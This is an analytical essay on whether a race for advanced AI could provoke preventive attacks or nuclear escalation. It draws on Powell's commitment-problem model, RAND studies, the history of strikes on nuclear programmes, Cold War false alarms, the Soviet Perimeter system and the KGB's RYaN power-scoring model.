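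In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that the size and speed of a shift in power are critical to whether the declining state attacks. The rising state can make up for a small or slow shift by conceding something now. But if the declining state stands to lose more next year than its rival can hand over this year, no offer is large enough to prevent an attack.

Powell's main historical example, the approach of war in 1939, suggests that better information about a rival can lead to war. Britain began the 1930s unsure what Hitler wanted and made one concession after another. It fought once it had learned enough about his aims to know that it would rather fight than satisfy them. Clear evidence about a rival's AI could also lead a government to war if it confirmed that government's worst fear.

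Only one state can hold a decisive lead in AI. Powell argues that even when a prize can't be divided, there are deals that both sides would prefer to war, such as drawing lots for it. But the loser would then have to accept the result while the winner grew stronger, so the problem is again commitment.

Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why an American promise about powerful AI would be especially hard to believe. A state usually keeps its promises partly because breaking them would damage its finances or reputation, but that damage might look trivial to a state that could dominate everyone else. Intentions can also change. Beijing might trust the current president but fear a successor, or fear that overwhelming power would change the current one.

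### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year 0.9 times as much as this year. Holding the whole stake forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now but only 0.2 from next year on. War lowers each side's payoff by c a year, whoever wins, so fighting now is worth 10 × (0.5 − c) to the declining state.

The rising state can offer its rival this year's entire stake, which is worth 1. From next year it will concede only what the rival could get by fighting, which is 0.2 − c a year. Those later concessions are worth 9 × (0.2 − c) today, or nothing if c is above 0.2.

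| Yearly cost of war (c) | Value of fighting now | Value of the best offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.9 | Fight |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | Fight |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Accept |

The declining state therefore does better by attacking whenever c is below 0.4. But when c is 0.1, both states would prefer a deal in which the rising state gave up 0.45 of the stake every year. The declining state would get 4.5 in total and the rising state 5.5, while each would get only 4 from a war. The deal fails because next year the declining state could win only 0.1 a year by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to keep giving up 0.45.

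The speed of the decline matters as much as Powell's argument implies. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by three percentage points a year for ten years, it would end at the same 0.2, but the state would never do better by attacking, even if war caused no losses, because each year the rising state could offer it enough to make waiting another year worthwhile.

The limit of 0.4 depends on how the example models the damage from war. In Powell's own model, fighting destroys part of the prize, so a state that loses the war and gets nothing is unaffected by the damage. Under that assumption, with the other numbers unchanged, attacking is worthwhile as long as war destroys less than about 69% of the prize.

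In the model so far, the declining state knows that the shift is coming. If it has only heard a rumour, the balance may instead stay even, and its rival would then keep conceding 0.5 − c a year. With a cost c of 0.1, waiting is worth 4.6 if the rumour is false and 1.9 if it is true, while fighting is worth 4. Attacking is therefore the better choice once the state thinks the rumour is more than 22% likely to be true. With a cost of 0.3, the threshold rises to 44%.

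These numbers are low. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a single informant raised a government's estimate that a secret AI system existed from 5% to 24%, which would be enough to justify a war in which it expected small losses. But a secret system would not necessarily shift the balance of power. Patell and Guest point out that a rival of the United States may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that America is on course to get one, and that America would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If Beijing gave the first claim a 60% chance, and each later claim a 60% chance if the ones before it were true, the chance of all three would be just under 22%. Beijing could then do better by waiting, even though it thought each step more likely than not.

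### Why nuclear war falls outside the range

Nuclear war could destroy far more than the two sides are arguing about, so the losses from war, c, would be well above 0.4 and might be several times the whole stake. If c is 0.5, a war with an even chance of total victory has an expected value of zero. If c is higher, the declining state does better at those odds to give up everything than to attack, even if it is certain that the shift is coming.

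An attacker might nevertheless gamble that the war would stay limited. Suppose a strike on data centres caused a loss of 0.05 a year by itself, and a nuclear war would add 5. The expected loss stays below 0.4 if the attacker puts the chance of nuclear escalation below 7%. Katzke and Futerman have this kind of gamble in mind when they suggest that China or Russia might attack American data centres and chip plants with cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear ones. The decision would depend on a small probability that nobody knows how to measure, and a leader who wanted to attack could easily persuade himself that it was 5% rather than 10%.

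Fear for the state's survival could also make nuclear war seem worthwhile. The example assumes that a government that waits will, at worst, get nothing. If it expected a rival's superintelligence to do it further harm worth 0.6 a year, waiting would be worth −4.4. A war that did it harm worth 0.9 a year would be worth −4, so attacking would be better than waiting. But a government that starts a nuclear war is likely to lose its country and its hold on power anyway. Katzke and Futerman concede that full American retaliation would threaten an attacker about as much as American superintelligence would. A government that believes them would still be tempted only by the limited attack.

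### RAND's framework for preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI would create these pressures in practice. They later published the study with RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 430* that their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

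The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to arrive fast, to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and to give whoever gets it first a lasting lead. It is weaker if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind has time to catch up. The evidence up to December 2026 is mixed. AI is improving very quickly, but China's short lag doesn't suggest that whoever is first will have a lasting advantage.

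The second and third variables depend on what an attacker could target. If AGI needs a few enormous data centres, the targets are obvious. Dispersed and hardened data centres would be harder and more expensive to attack. The cost also includes the victim's retaliation, which could be nuclear if the United States and China were involved.

Believing that a stronger rival would make intolerable demands is one form of believing that conflict is inevitable. In the worked example, a declining state that was sure of a war next year whatever it did would choose between fighting now, with an even chance of winning, and fighting later, with a one-in-five chance. Attacking now would be the better choice at any cost below 2.2, compared with 0.4 when peace is possible. A Chinese or American leader who considered a war over Taiwan certain would therefore be much more dangerous than one who only feared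 losing the AI race.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. A state with a monopoly is at its strongest, so an attack is more likely to work and its rival can offer it little that it could not take by force. In the example, with a cost of 0.1, a state with an even chance of winning needs to expect that chance to fall by about seven percentage points next year before attacking is worthwhile. A state with a 90% chance needs to expect a fall of just over two points. An American government that reached AGI first could thus become more tempted to strike as China closed the gap.

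Clark concludes that a government informed enough to take AGI seriously can prepare for it, but might also go to war over it. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a separate study, expects that uncertainty could either encourage or deter an attack. Leaders may imagine the worst about a technology they don't understand, or they may refuse to take a great risk over a danger whose size and timing are unknown.

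Other analysts think an attack is much more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before the first state builds it. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to destroy its position, and a 60% chance that it would then act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, for a combined probability of 42%. Delaney and RAND differ partly because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as open attacks, while RAND's Burdette and Demelash mainly estimate the chance of war. A government could use cyberattacks or sabotage in the hope of avoiding a war.

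### The record of preventive strikes

The closest historical parallel is the spread of nuclear weapons, which could also shift power suddenly. The United States had the first chance to stop it. Soon after the Second World War, General Groves argued that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. In those years Russell mainly proposed threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy, though he was prepared to see the threat carried out.

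The United States never came close to acting on such advice. It had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. A military committee concluded in 1949 that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American leaders also thought they had time, since the CIA expected no Soviet bomb until about 1953. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to compel peace in August 1950, the Truman administration disowned the remark. Eisenhower privately wondered in 1953 whether the country might have a duty to start a war while it could still win, but his administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

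China was a weaker target. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the military balance and that an attack would probably only delay it. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the fallout showed that China had used enriched uranium, so a raid on the suspected plutonium works might have missed the plant that made the bomb's fuel.

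Five years later, the Soviet Union threatened China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the border in March 1969, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington later asked over lunch how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Historians disagree about whether Moscow intended to attack. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert in October, but they also agreed to border talks. China by then had a small number of nuclear weapons and a huge army, and the Soviet Union did not attack. If the threat was a bluff, it was useful in getting China to negotiate, but it also frightened a nuclear-armed country into preparing for war.

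Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak had a much easier target, a reactor that had not started up in a country that could not reply with nuclear weapons. The strike permanently eliminated the reactor, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret weapons programme, based on enriching uranium, in place of a hesitant effort. Iraq had made considerable progress by 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the work. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 went better, since Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt.

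Iran had spread its nuclear programme over several sites and buried one of them under a mountain. In June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear facilities and killed more than a dozen scientists, and the United States then dropped its heaviest penetrating bombs on the enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Iran could have moved in a few vehicles. Iran also stopped cooperating with the inspectors, so its enemies knew less about the programme than before the attack. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months later. The second war had wider aims, so it doesn't prove that the first had failed, but the preventive attack had not settled the conflict for long.

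*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, is a statistical study of attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. It found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had already fought the other country, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if the two had sharply different foreign policy interests. These findings fit RAND's fourth variable because they all bear on whether a government expects its rival to be dangerous. The United States and China have opposed interests and very different political systems, but their armies have not fought each other since the Korean War.

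Governments have often considered attacking a rival over its nuclear program and decided against it. The five best-documented cases are the American debates about the Soviet Union, China and, in 1994, North Korea, the Soviet threat to China, and India's plans against Pakistan in the early 1980s. There were surely more, because governments keep such plans secret. By comparison, governments have carried out peacetime attacks on three countries, Iraq, Syria and Iran. The four countries that escaped attack all have nuclear weapons today. Iraq and Syria never got them, but this does not show that bombing works, because the attackers chose countries that were weak and far from building a weapon.

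The theory fits these cases fairly well. States attacked when they feared a large shift and expected to lose little by attacking, and they held back when they expected to lose a lot or the shift looked small. But nobody recorded the leaders' estimates of p and c, so it is easy to make the theory fit after the event. For AI, the most relevant fact is that no state has launched a preventive attack on the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack, though. In June 2025 Ukraine damaged Russian bombers that can carry them, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine was already fighting for its survival.

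### What an attack on an AI programme could hit

Data centres are the obvious target. Delaney notes that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places and fairly easy to sabotage or destroy. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. An attacker could also shut down a site without hitting the chips by damaging its substation, unless the site has its own generators, because utilities can wait two years or more for a large transformer.

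An attack would slow training by less than the share of chips it destroyed. Suppose that 40% of a country's AI chips are training new models, the rest are serving customers, and an attack destroys 60% of all the chips. The government could order companies to stop serving customers and use all the surviving chips for training, which would then have as much computing power as before. To meet Delaney's test of a six-month delay by stretching a four-month training run to ten months, the attacker would have to destroy 84% of the chips. The true figure is somewhat lower because surviving chips in scattered buildings would work together less efficiently. Destroying enough chips would still require a campaign against dozens of sites deep inside a nuclear power's territory.

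Rebuilding could be quick if the victim had spare chips. xAI got its first large data centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024. An attack on the chip supply would do longer-lasting damage, because a new factory for advanced chips takes years to build and equip. Losing Taiwan's output would hurt the United States far more than China, because American export controls already prevent China from buying most of it. This gives China a possible AI motive for attacking or blockading Taiwan, on top of its claim to the island, and gives the United States a strong reason to protect the factories. Existing chips would keep running after an attack or blockade, so the shortage would come too late to stop a leader that was only months from completing its system.

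Delaney includes killing researchers among China's options, but this would probably achieve less. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists for more than a decade without ending the programme. Chinese AI talent is spread over dozens of companies, many of its methods are public, and AI systems do a growing share of the research. Murdering civilians in a rival's cities would also enrage the public there, making it harder for the rival's government to defend a limited response.

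The model itself is the hardest thing to destroy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. After training, a laboratory can hide copies, much as Iran could hide its uranium. The owner still needs many chips to run the model at scale, so bombing data centres would limit how many copies could work on weapons or further research. But an attack loses much of its value once training ends, so a frightened government faces pressure to attack early, when its evidence is weakest.

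Corrupting a model may be more practical than destroying it. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unsure whether it could trust its own systems. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges before Iran understood what was happening, but Iran replaced them within about a year. A laboratory that discovered tampering could restore an earlier saved copy of its model, but would lose weeks or months of work.

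A state that is behind could also steal its rival's model. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft narrows the gap, whereas an attack only delays its growth, and the victim may never notice the theft. Stealing a model would help China less than the United States, because China has fewer chips to run it on.

A strike on any target would therefore at most delay the rival, and a delay is worth much less than a victory. In the worked example, war settles the dispute permanently, so the declining state will accept losses of up to 0.4 a year from fighting, or 4 in total. A strike that delays the shift in power by one year gains that state at most one more year of the whole stake, worth 0.9. The attacker would have to strike again each time the rival recovered, and a rival that expects another attack will build underground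 and conceal more.

The victim could also strike back at the same kind of target. The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, and most of its large data centres stand in the open, so it could lose the lead it was trying to protect in an exchange of strikes. If China struck first, it would face a different problem, because its land-based missiles that can reach the American interior are built to carry nuclear warheads, and an officer watching one on radar could not tell that its target was a data centre.

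## Fear of a first strike and the time left to decide

The officer would have to report the missile as a possible nuclear attack, and the American government would have less than half an hour to respond. Fear of an attack can also start a war before anyone has launched a weapon. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), now a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). In his example, a householder takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

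### When self-defence means striking first

In Schelling's example, two states each value peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and a war in which both attack at once at 0. Both therefore prefer peace to victory. Let P be the chance that the rival attacks, whether by mistake, out of irrationality or because it secretly prefers war. Holding back is worth 1 − 1.5P on average and attacking is worth 0.5 − 0.5P, so a state should hold back as long as P is below 50%.

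Schelling found that if both states know the risks and calculate coolly, their fears of each other don't turn small risks of attack into a large one. With a 20% risk on each side, both hold back and the risks stay the same. But if the risk that one side will attack is slightly over 50%, the other attacks to protect itself, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

Fear grows gradually when people act out of nervousness or when states depend on imperfect warning systems. An officer may mistake a seagull for a bomber or dismiss a real bomber as a seagull, and for a given system, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that grows more afraid of attack will demand less evidence before it responds. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival reason to demand less evidence too. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1%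 plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 2%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 10%, and if each adds all of it, both keep rising.

### What a rumour of a disarming AI would change

Suppose one of these states hears that its rival has an AI able to find its submarines or disable its command network, and so lowers the value it assigns to suffering a surprise attack from −0.5 to −2. Holding back is then worth 1 − 3P, which is better than attacking only if P is below 20%. At a risk of 30%, the state would have held back before the rumour but now does better to attack. As with the rumour of a secret training run, even a rival that knows the story is false does better to attack if it sees that the other state is about to.

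If both sides have second-strike forces, suffering a surprise attack is hardly worse than fighting a war that both start at once. Neither side then gains much by striking first, and the threshold rises towards 100%. Schelling drew the odd conclusion that a state may benefit from visibly weakening its own ability to surprise an enemy, or even from paying to improve the enemy's alert system.

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared an American ability that did not exist. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, backed Operation RYaN, a search for signs that the United States was preparing a first strike. According to the London think tank Chatham House, the resulting reports were often inflated and increased demand for more. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to develop missile defences in space, which was still only research. A secret American review, quoted in The World's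 *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), later concluded that Soviet leaders had believed the United States was seeking "decisive strategic superiority", possibly in order to strike first.

One experiment suggests that uncertainty about a rival's AI need not make people more aggressive. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, and reported the results in *Algorithmic Stability*. The organisers told only some players how advanced the rival's AI was. The two groups chose similar responses, with no statistically significant difference, and the players who weren't told put more effort into diplomacy. But 29 players are too few to reveal a modest effect. Both states in the game also had second-strike forces, and nobody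 told the players that the rival's AI might threaten theirs, so the games did not test the most relevant fear, that of a disarming first strike.

### From launch to impact

If a crisis does lead to a launch, or to a report of one, the flight time of the missiles sets the limit. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair reconstructed the American procedure for a Russian attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019):

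| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Officers alert the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates while ground radars check the attack |
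| 17–18 | The president gives an order and proves his identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

This schedule gives the president about seven minutes to deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* puts the time to weigh alternatives at two to three minutes at best. All three estimates assume a flight of around half an hour. Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast would arrive sooner, and Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles would probably escape detection altogether. Other countries may have less warning. Ryabikhin's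 *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) reports that only Russia and the United States had full early-warning systems in 2019.

The hurry comes from launch on warning, the option of firing missiles on sensor evidence before incoming warheads land. Missiles in silos can't move, so a president who waits may lose them. Submarines don't face this deadline, and in Blair's timeline they begin firing only after the first Russian warheads have exploded. A president could therefore ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survived. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this would reduce the danger of responding to a false alarm, though any nuclear explosion on American soil would be a catastrophe.

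*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, explains that American policy keeps the option of launch on warning but does not rely on it. The pressure to use it would be strong only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. Chambers and colleagues consider such an attack extremely unlikely, but they would keep the option because it prevents an attacker from counting on destroying the missiles in their silos.

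Submarines reassure a president only if the president believes they are safe. If advisers reported that a rival's AI had located them, the land-based missiles might seem to be the only deterrent left, and waiting would look far more dangerous. A president who feared losing contact with the forces would feel similar pressure. A rumour about AI could therefore make launch on warning more likely even if missile flight times stayed the same.

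### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack because a simulated attack meant for a test had got into the live warning system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays an explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote for President Carter. Within a minute, officers at other command centres saw that the signals they received directly from satellites and radars showed no attack. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes. No nuclear forces went on higher alert, but ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

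The alarm on 3 June 1980 lasted much longer. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), a website run by the researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructed it from declassified files. At about 2.25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200. Within about two minutes the command ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, but false numbers kept appearing, including 2,020 land-based missiles. After 24 minutes, when everyone apparently knew the data were wrong, an officer called a higher-level conference, supposedly to close the matter. As a result, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert ended after 33 minutes, by which time real missiles would have landed.

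The fault lay in a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, to check that the line was working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The error recurred on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce it. Bomber crews started their engines a second time, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other centres ended their conference.

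One of these alarms almost reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call reported a false alarm. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) puts it in June 1980, which better fits the hour and the numbers on the displays.

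The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from a satellite system meant to give leaders more time to decide. Ground radars gave Moscow as much as 15 minutes' warning, and the new satellites could extend that to about 30. That night a satellite reported one American missile, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that it had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. The system classified the warning as highly reliable, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, knew it had been having problems. He had no confirmation from radar, and he did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He put the odds that the attack was real at 50–50 and reported a false alarm.

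If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to confirm it and the Soviet leader would have had to order a response. Chatham House estimates that they had eight to 15 minutes for checks. It is not clear whether the satellite warnings also went to the general staff automatically. Popular accounts often overstate Petrov's role by saying he stopped a launch single-handedly, but his decision was still important because a confirmed warning would have reached leaders who already feared an American first strike.

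### How expecting an attack changes an alarm

In both American cases, officers could compare the alarm with other sensors, and relations with Moscow, though poor, gave them no reason to expect an attack that day. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's warning that the same faults could have had worse results during a serious confrontation. By Bayes' rule, the same alarm would indicate a higher probability of attack if officers already had reason to expect one.

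Suppose a sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. That is a far better false alarm rate than NORAD managed in 1979 and 1980. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, ten million days would bring 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so an alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. If leaders instead think the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100, they would expect 99,000 real alarms and 990 false ones over the same number of days, and would conclude that an alarm has a 99% chance of being real.

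Even when a second sensor shows no attack, more doubt remains in a crisis than on a calm day. Suppose a radar that also catches 99% of attacks shows nothing. On a calm day, that cuts the chance of attack from 9% to about 0.1%. In the crisis, it cuts the chance only from 99% to about 50%. A third independent sensor would also have to show nothing before the chance fell to about 1%, and waiting for it would use up minutes.

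Chambers and colleagues count the international situation among the safeguards, because officers would take it into account when judging a warning. This helps in quiet times, but if leaders believe that a rival's AI has given it the means to disarm them, they will think an attack more likely before any sensor has detected anything. Taking the situation into account then makes a false alarm more convincing.

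### Pre-delegation and Perimeter

A government that would have little warning of an attack can also arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders. One method is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. President Eisenhower approved guidelines for pre-delegation in May 1957, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a draft order published in The President and the Bomb, covered cases where "time and circumstances do not permit a decision by the President". It excluded minor attacks but left the commander to judge whether there was time for the President to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported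 that the files suggest Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept Eisenhower's instructions.

The Soviet Union automated more of the work. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described its Perimeter system from interviews with people who had built and run it. In a crisis, the general staff would switch the system on by sending part of the unlock codes to a radio station with a small crew. If the equipment then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would put together a launch order and transmit it to special rockets. These would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order directly to the missiles, which could fire without action by their crews. In a test in November 1984, one such rocket relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched about 40 minutes later.

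The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed claim that it uses AI software, and its current capabilities are secret.

Both arrangements can reduce the pressure to launch on warning, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on a doubtful report. But they also increase the risk of a mistaken launch. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch from Perimeter rose in a crisis, which is when someone would switch it on. A rival could add to the danger by using AI in a cyberattack on military communications, which could cut the link to the general staff and so meet one of Perimeter's conditions. For this reason, CSIS warns attackers against blinding an adversary.

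### Minutes, days and months

Leaders have minutes to decide when missiles seem to be incoming, days when a crisis is getting worse, and perhaps months when they expect a rival to overtake them. AI could shorten or lengthen each of these periods, and a measure that helps with one may not help with another.

When missiles are in flight, AI could save time by combining satellite and radar data faster than officers can. If it let Strategic Command brief the president six minutes after launch instead of nine, the time for deliberation in Blair's timeline would rise from seven minutes to ten. Chambers and colleagues recommend better sensors and clearer displays for the same purpose. But the Soviet satellites of 1983 were also meant to provide extra minutes, and they had not been in service long enough for their makers to discover that clouds could cause false alarms. A new AI system would also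 be unproven, since nobody can test it on a real nuclear attack. Officers might also find it harder to question than a faulty number on a screen. And an enemy could use AI to break into the warning network and insert false signs of an attack, or disable the network so that the president had to decide with less information.

In a crisis that lasts days, the pressure to strike comes from opportunities that are about to close. In one example from Chambers and colleagues, American intelligence learns that North Korea is preparing to move its missile launchers from their base to hiding places, where they would be much harder to hit. If AI could track the launchers after they left, the United States would have more time to decide, because it would not have to strike before they moved. But if North Korea knew that hiding no longer worked, it might move the launchers earlier or threaten to use them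 sooner.

Better sensing can also calm a crisis by showing that a rival is not preparing to attack. CSIS argues that writers on AI and escalation often neglect this benefit. The players in its games wanted more surveillance, partly for early warning, but saw that the rival's automated systems might mistake the extra aircraft and satellites for preparations to strike. Operation RYaN illustrates that more information reassures only if the people collecting it are free to report that they have found nothing.

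A government that fears a power shift months away has time to seek a second opinion or talk to its rival, unlike a president with seven minutes to respond to a missile warning. The date of the shift is a forecast and could be wrong by years, as American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were. Faster AI research would bring the date closer and leave less time to check it. AI could also delay the shift by helping the threatened state find flaws in its command network or design better decoys, so that the rival would need a larger lead to disarm that state.

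A long deadline can turn into a short one, though. A government that expects to lose its deterrent by the summer might put its forces on alert in the spring, and its rival would probably do the same. Officers on both sides would then have reason to put the chance of an attack that day closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 100,000, and a false alarm from a faulty chip could convince them that one had begun.

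## How AI advice enters hurried military decisions

A government that expects a rival to overtake it wants to know when. In the 1970s the KGB built a computer model to compare American and Soviet power and warn Moscow when the gap became dangerous. Its analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever became decisively stronger than the Soviet Union. The model shared the name RYaN with the KGB's worldwide search for signs of an American first strike.

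### RYaN's score for Soviet power

The main source on the KGB's model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the secret review in which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found real fear in Moscow of a first strike. According to the board, the KGB began using the model in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen from the military, economic and political factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, reportedly received the results once a month.

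The result was a single score for Soviet power relative to American power, which the KGB fixed at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and comfortable at 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

A single score doesn't show how its components were weighted. In a made-up example, the Soviet Union scores 70 in military strength, 25 in economic strength and 40 in political strength. Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% give an overall score of 50.5, while weights of 20%, 60% and 20% give 37, which is below the danger line of 40. The score also needed a margin of error. If its standard error was five points, a reading of 45 left about a one in six chance that the true figure was already below 40.

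The model's main assumption was that a much stronger United States would be inclined to attack, and better data could not have corrected it. The United States had not attacked even when it alone had nuclear weapons. The model measured strength, but its users inferred intent from the result. The board suspects that a computer model appealed to the Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

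From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks on signs of an attack, under a programme called RYaN, even if they had found nothing new. None of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station sent alarming reports anyway, to satisfy the demand. Moscow also asked for information on the movement of gold, fine jewellery and rare paintings. The Americans unwittingly made matters worse through some double agents who, the FBI noted, had handed over material that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack.

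Historians dispute how much any of this influenced Soviet leaders. In November 1983 NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and the board thinks Soviet commanders may have feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues from Warsaw Pact archives that the leaders never believed this and that RYaN was still a "fledgling research and development project". The East German *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) supports the second point. It records a KGB general explaining in August 1984 that a division to lead the work had existed only since July and that the list of warning signs still needed revision. The KGB's catalogue of such signs, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations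 for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), came out that November, a year after the exercise.

The National Security Archive rejects the view that there was no crisis, citing a secret speech of March 1981 in which Andropov told KGB officers that the world situation was more acute than at any time since the Second World War. But Miles quotes Andropov telling the head of the East German secret police in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war, though they were not willing to start one. There is good evidence of pressure on KGB stations to report threats, but poor evidence that the computer brought the world close to war. The score of 45 dates from 1984, and the board itself found no military plan tied to the model and called the model's influence on the Politburo unclear.

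The NATO officers running Able Archer saw signs of the Soviet alert and did nothing in response. The board thinks they were right but acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what such signs might mean.

### What current systems do

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions to a human commander. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video.

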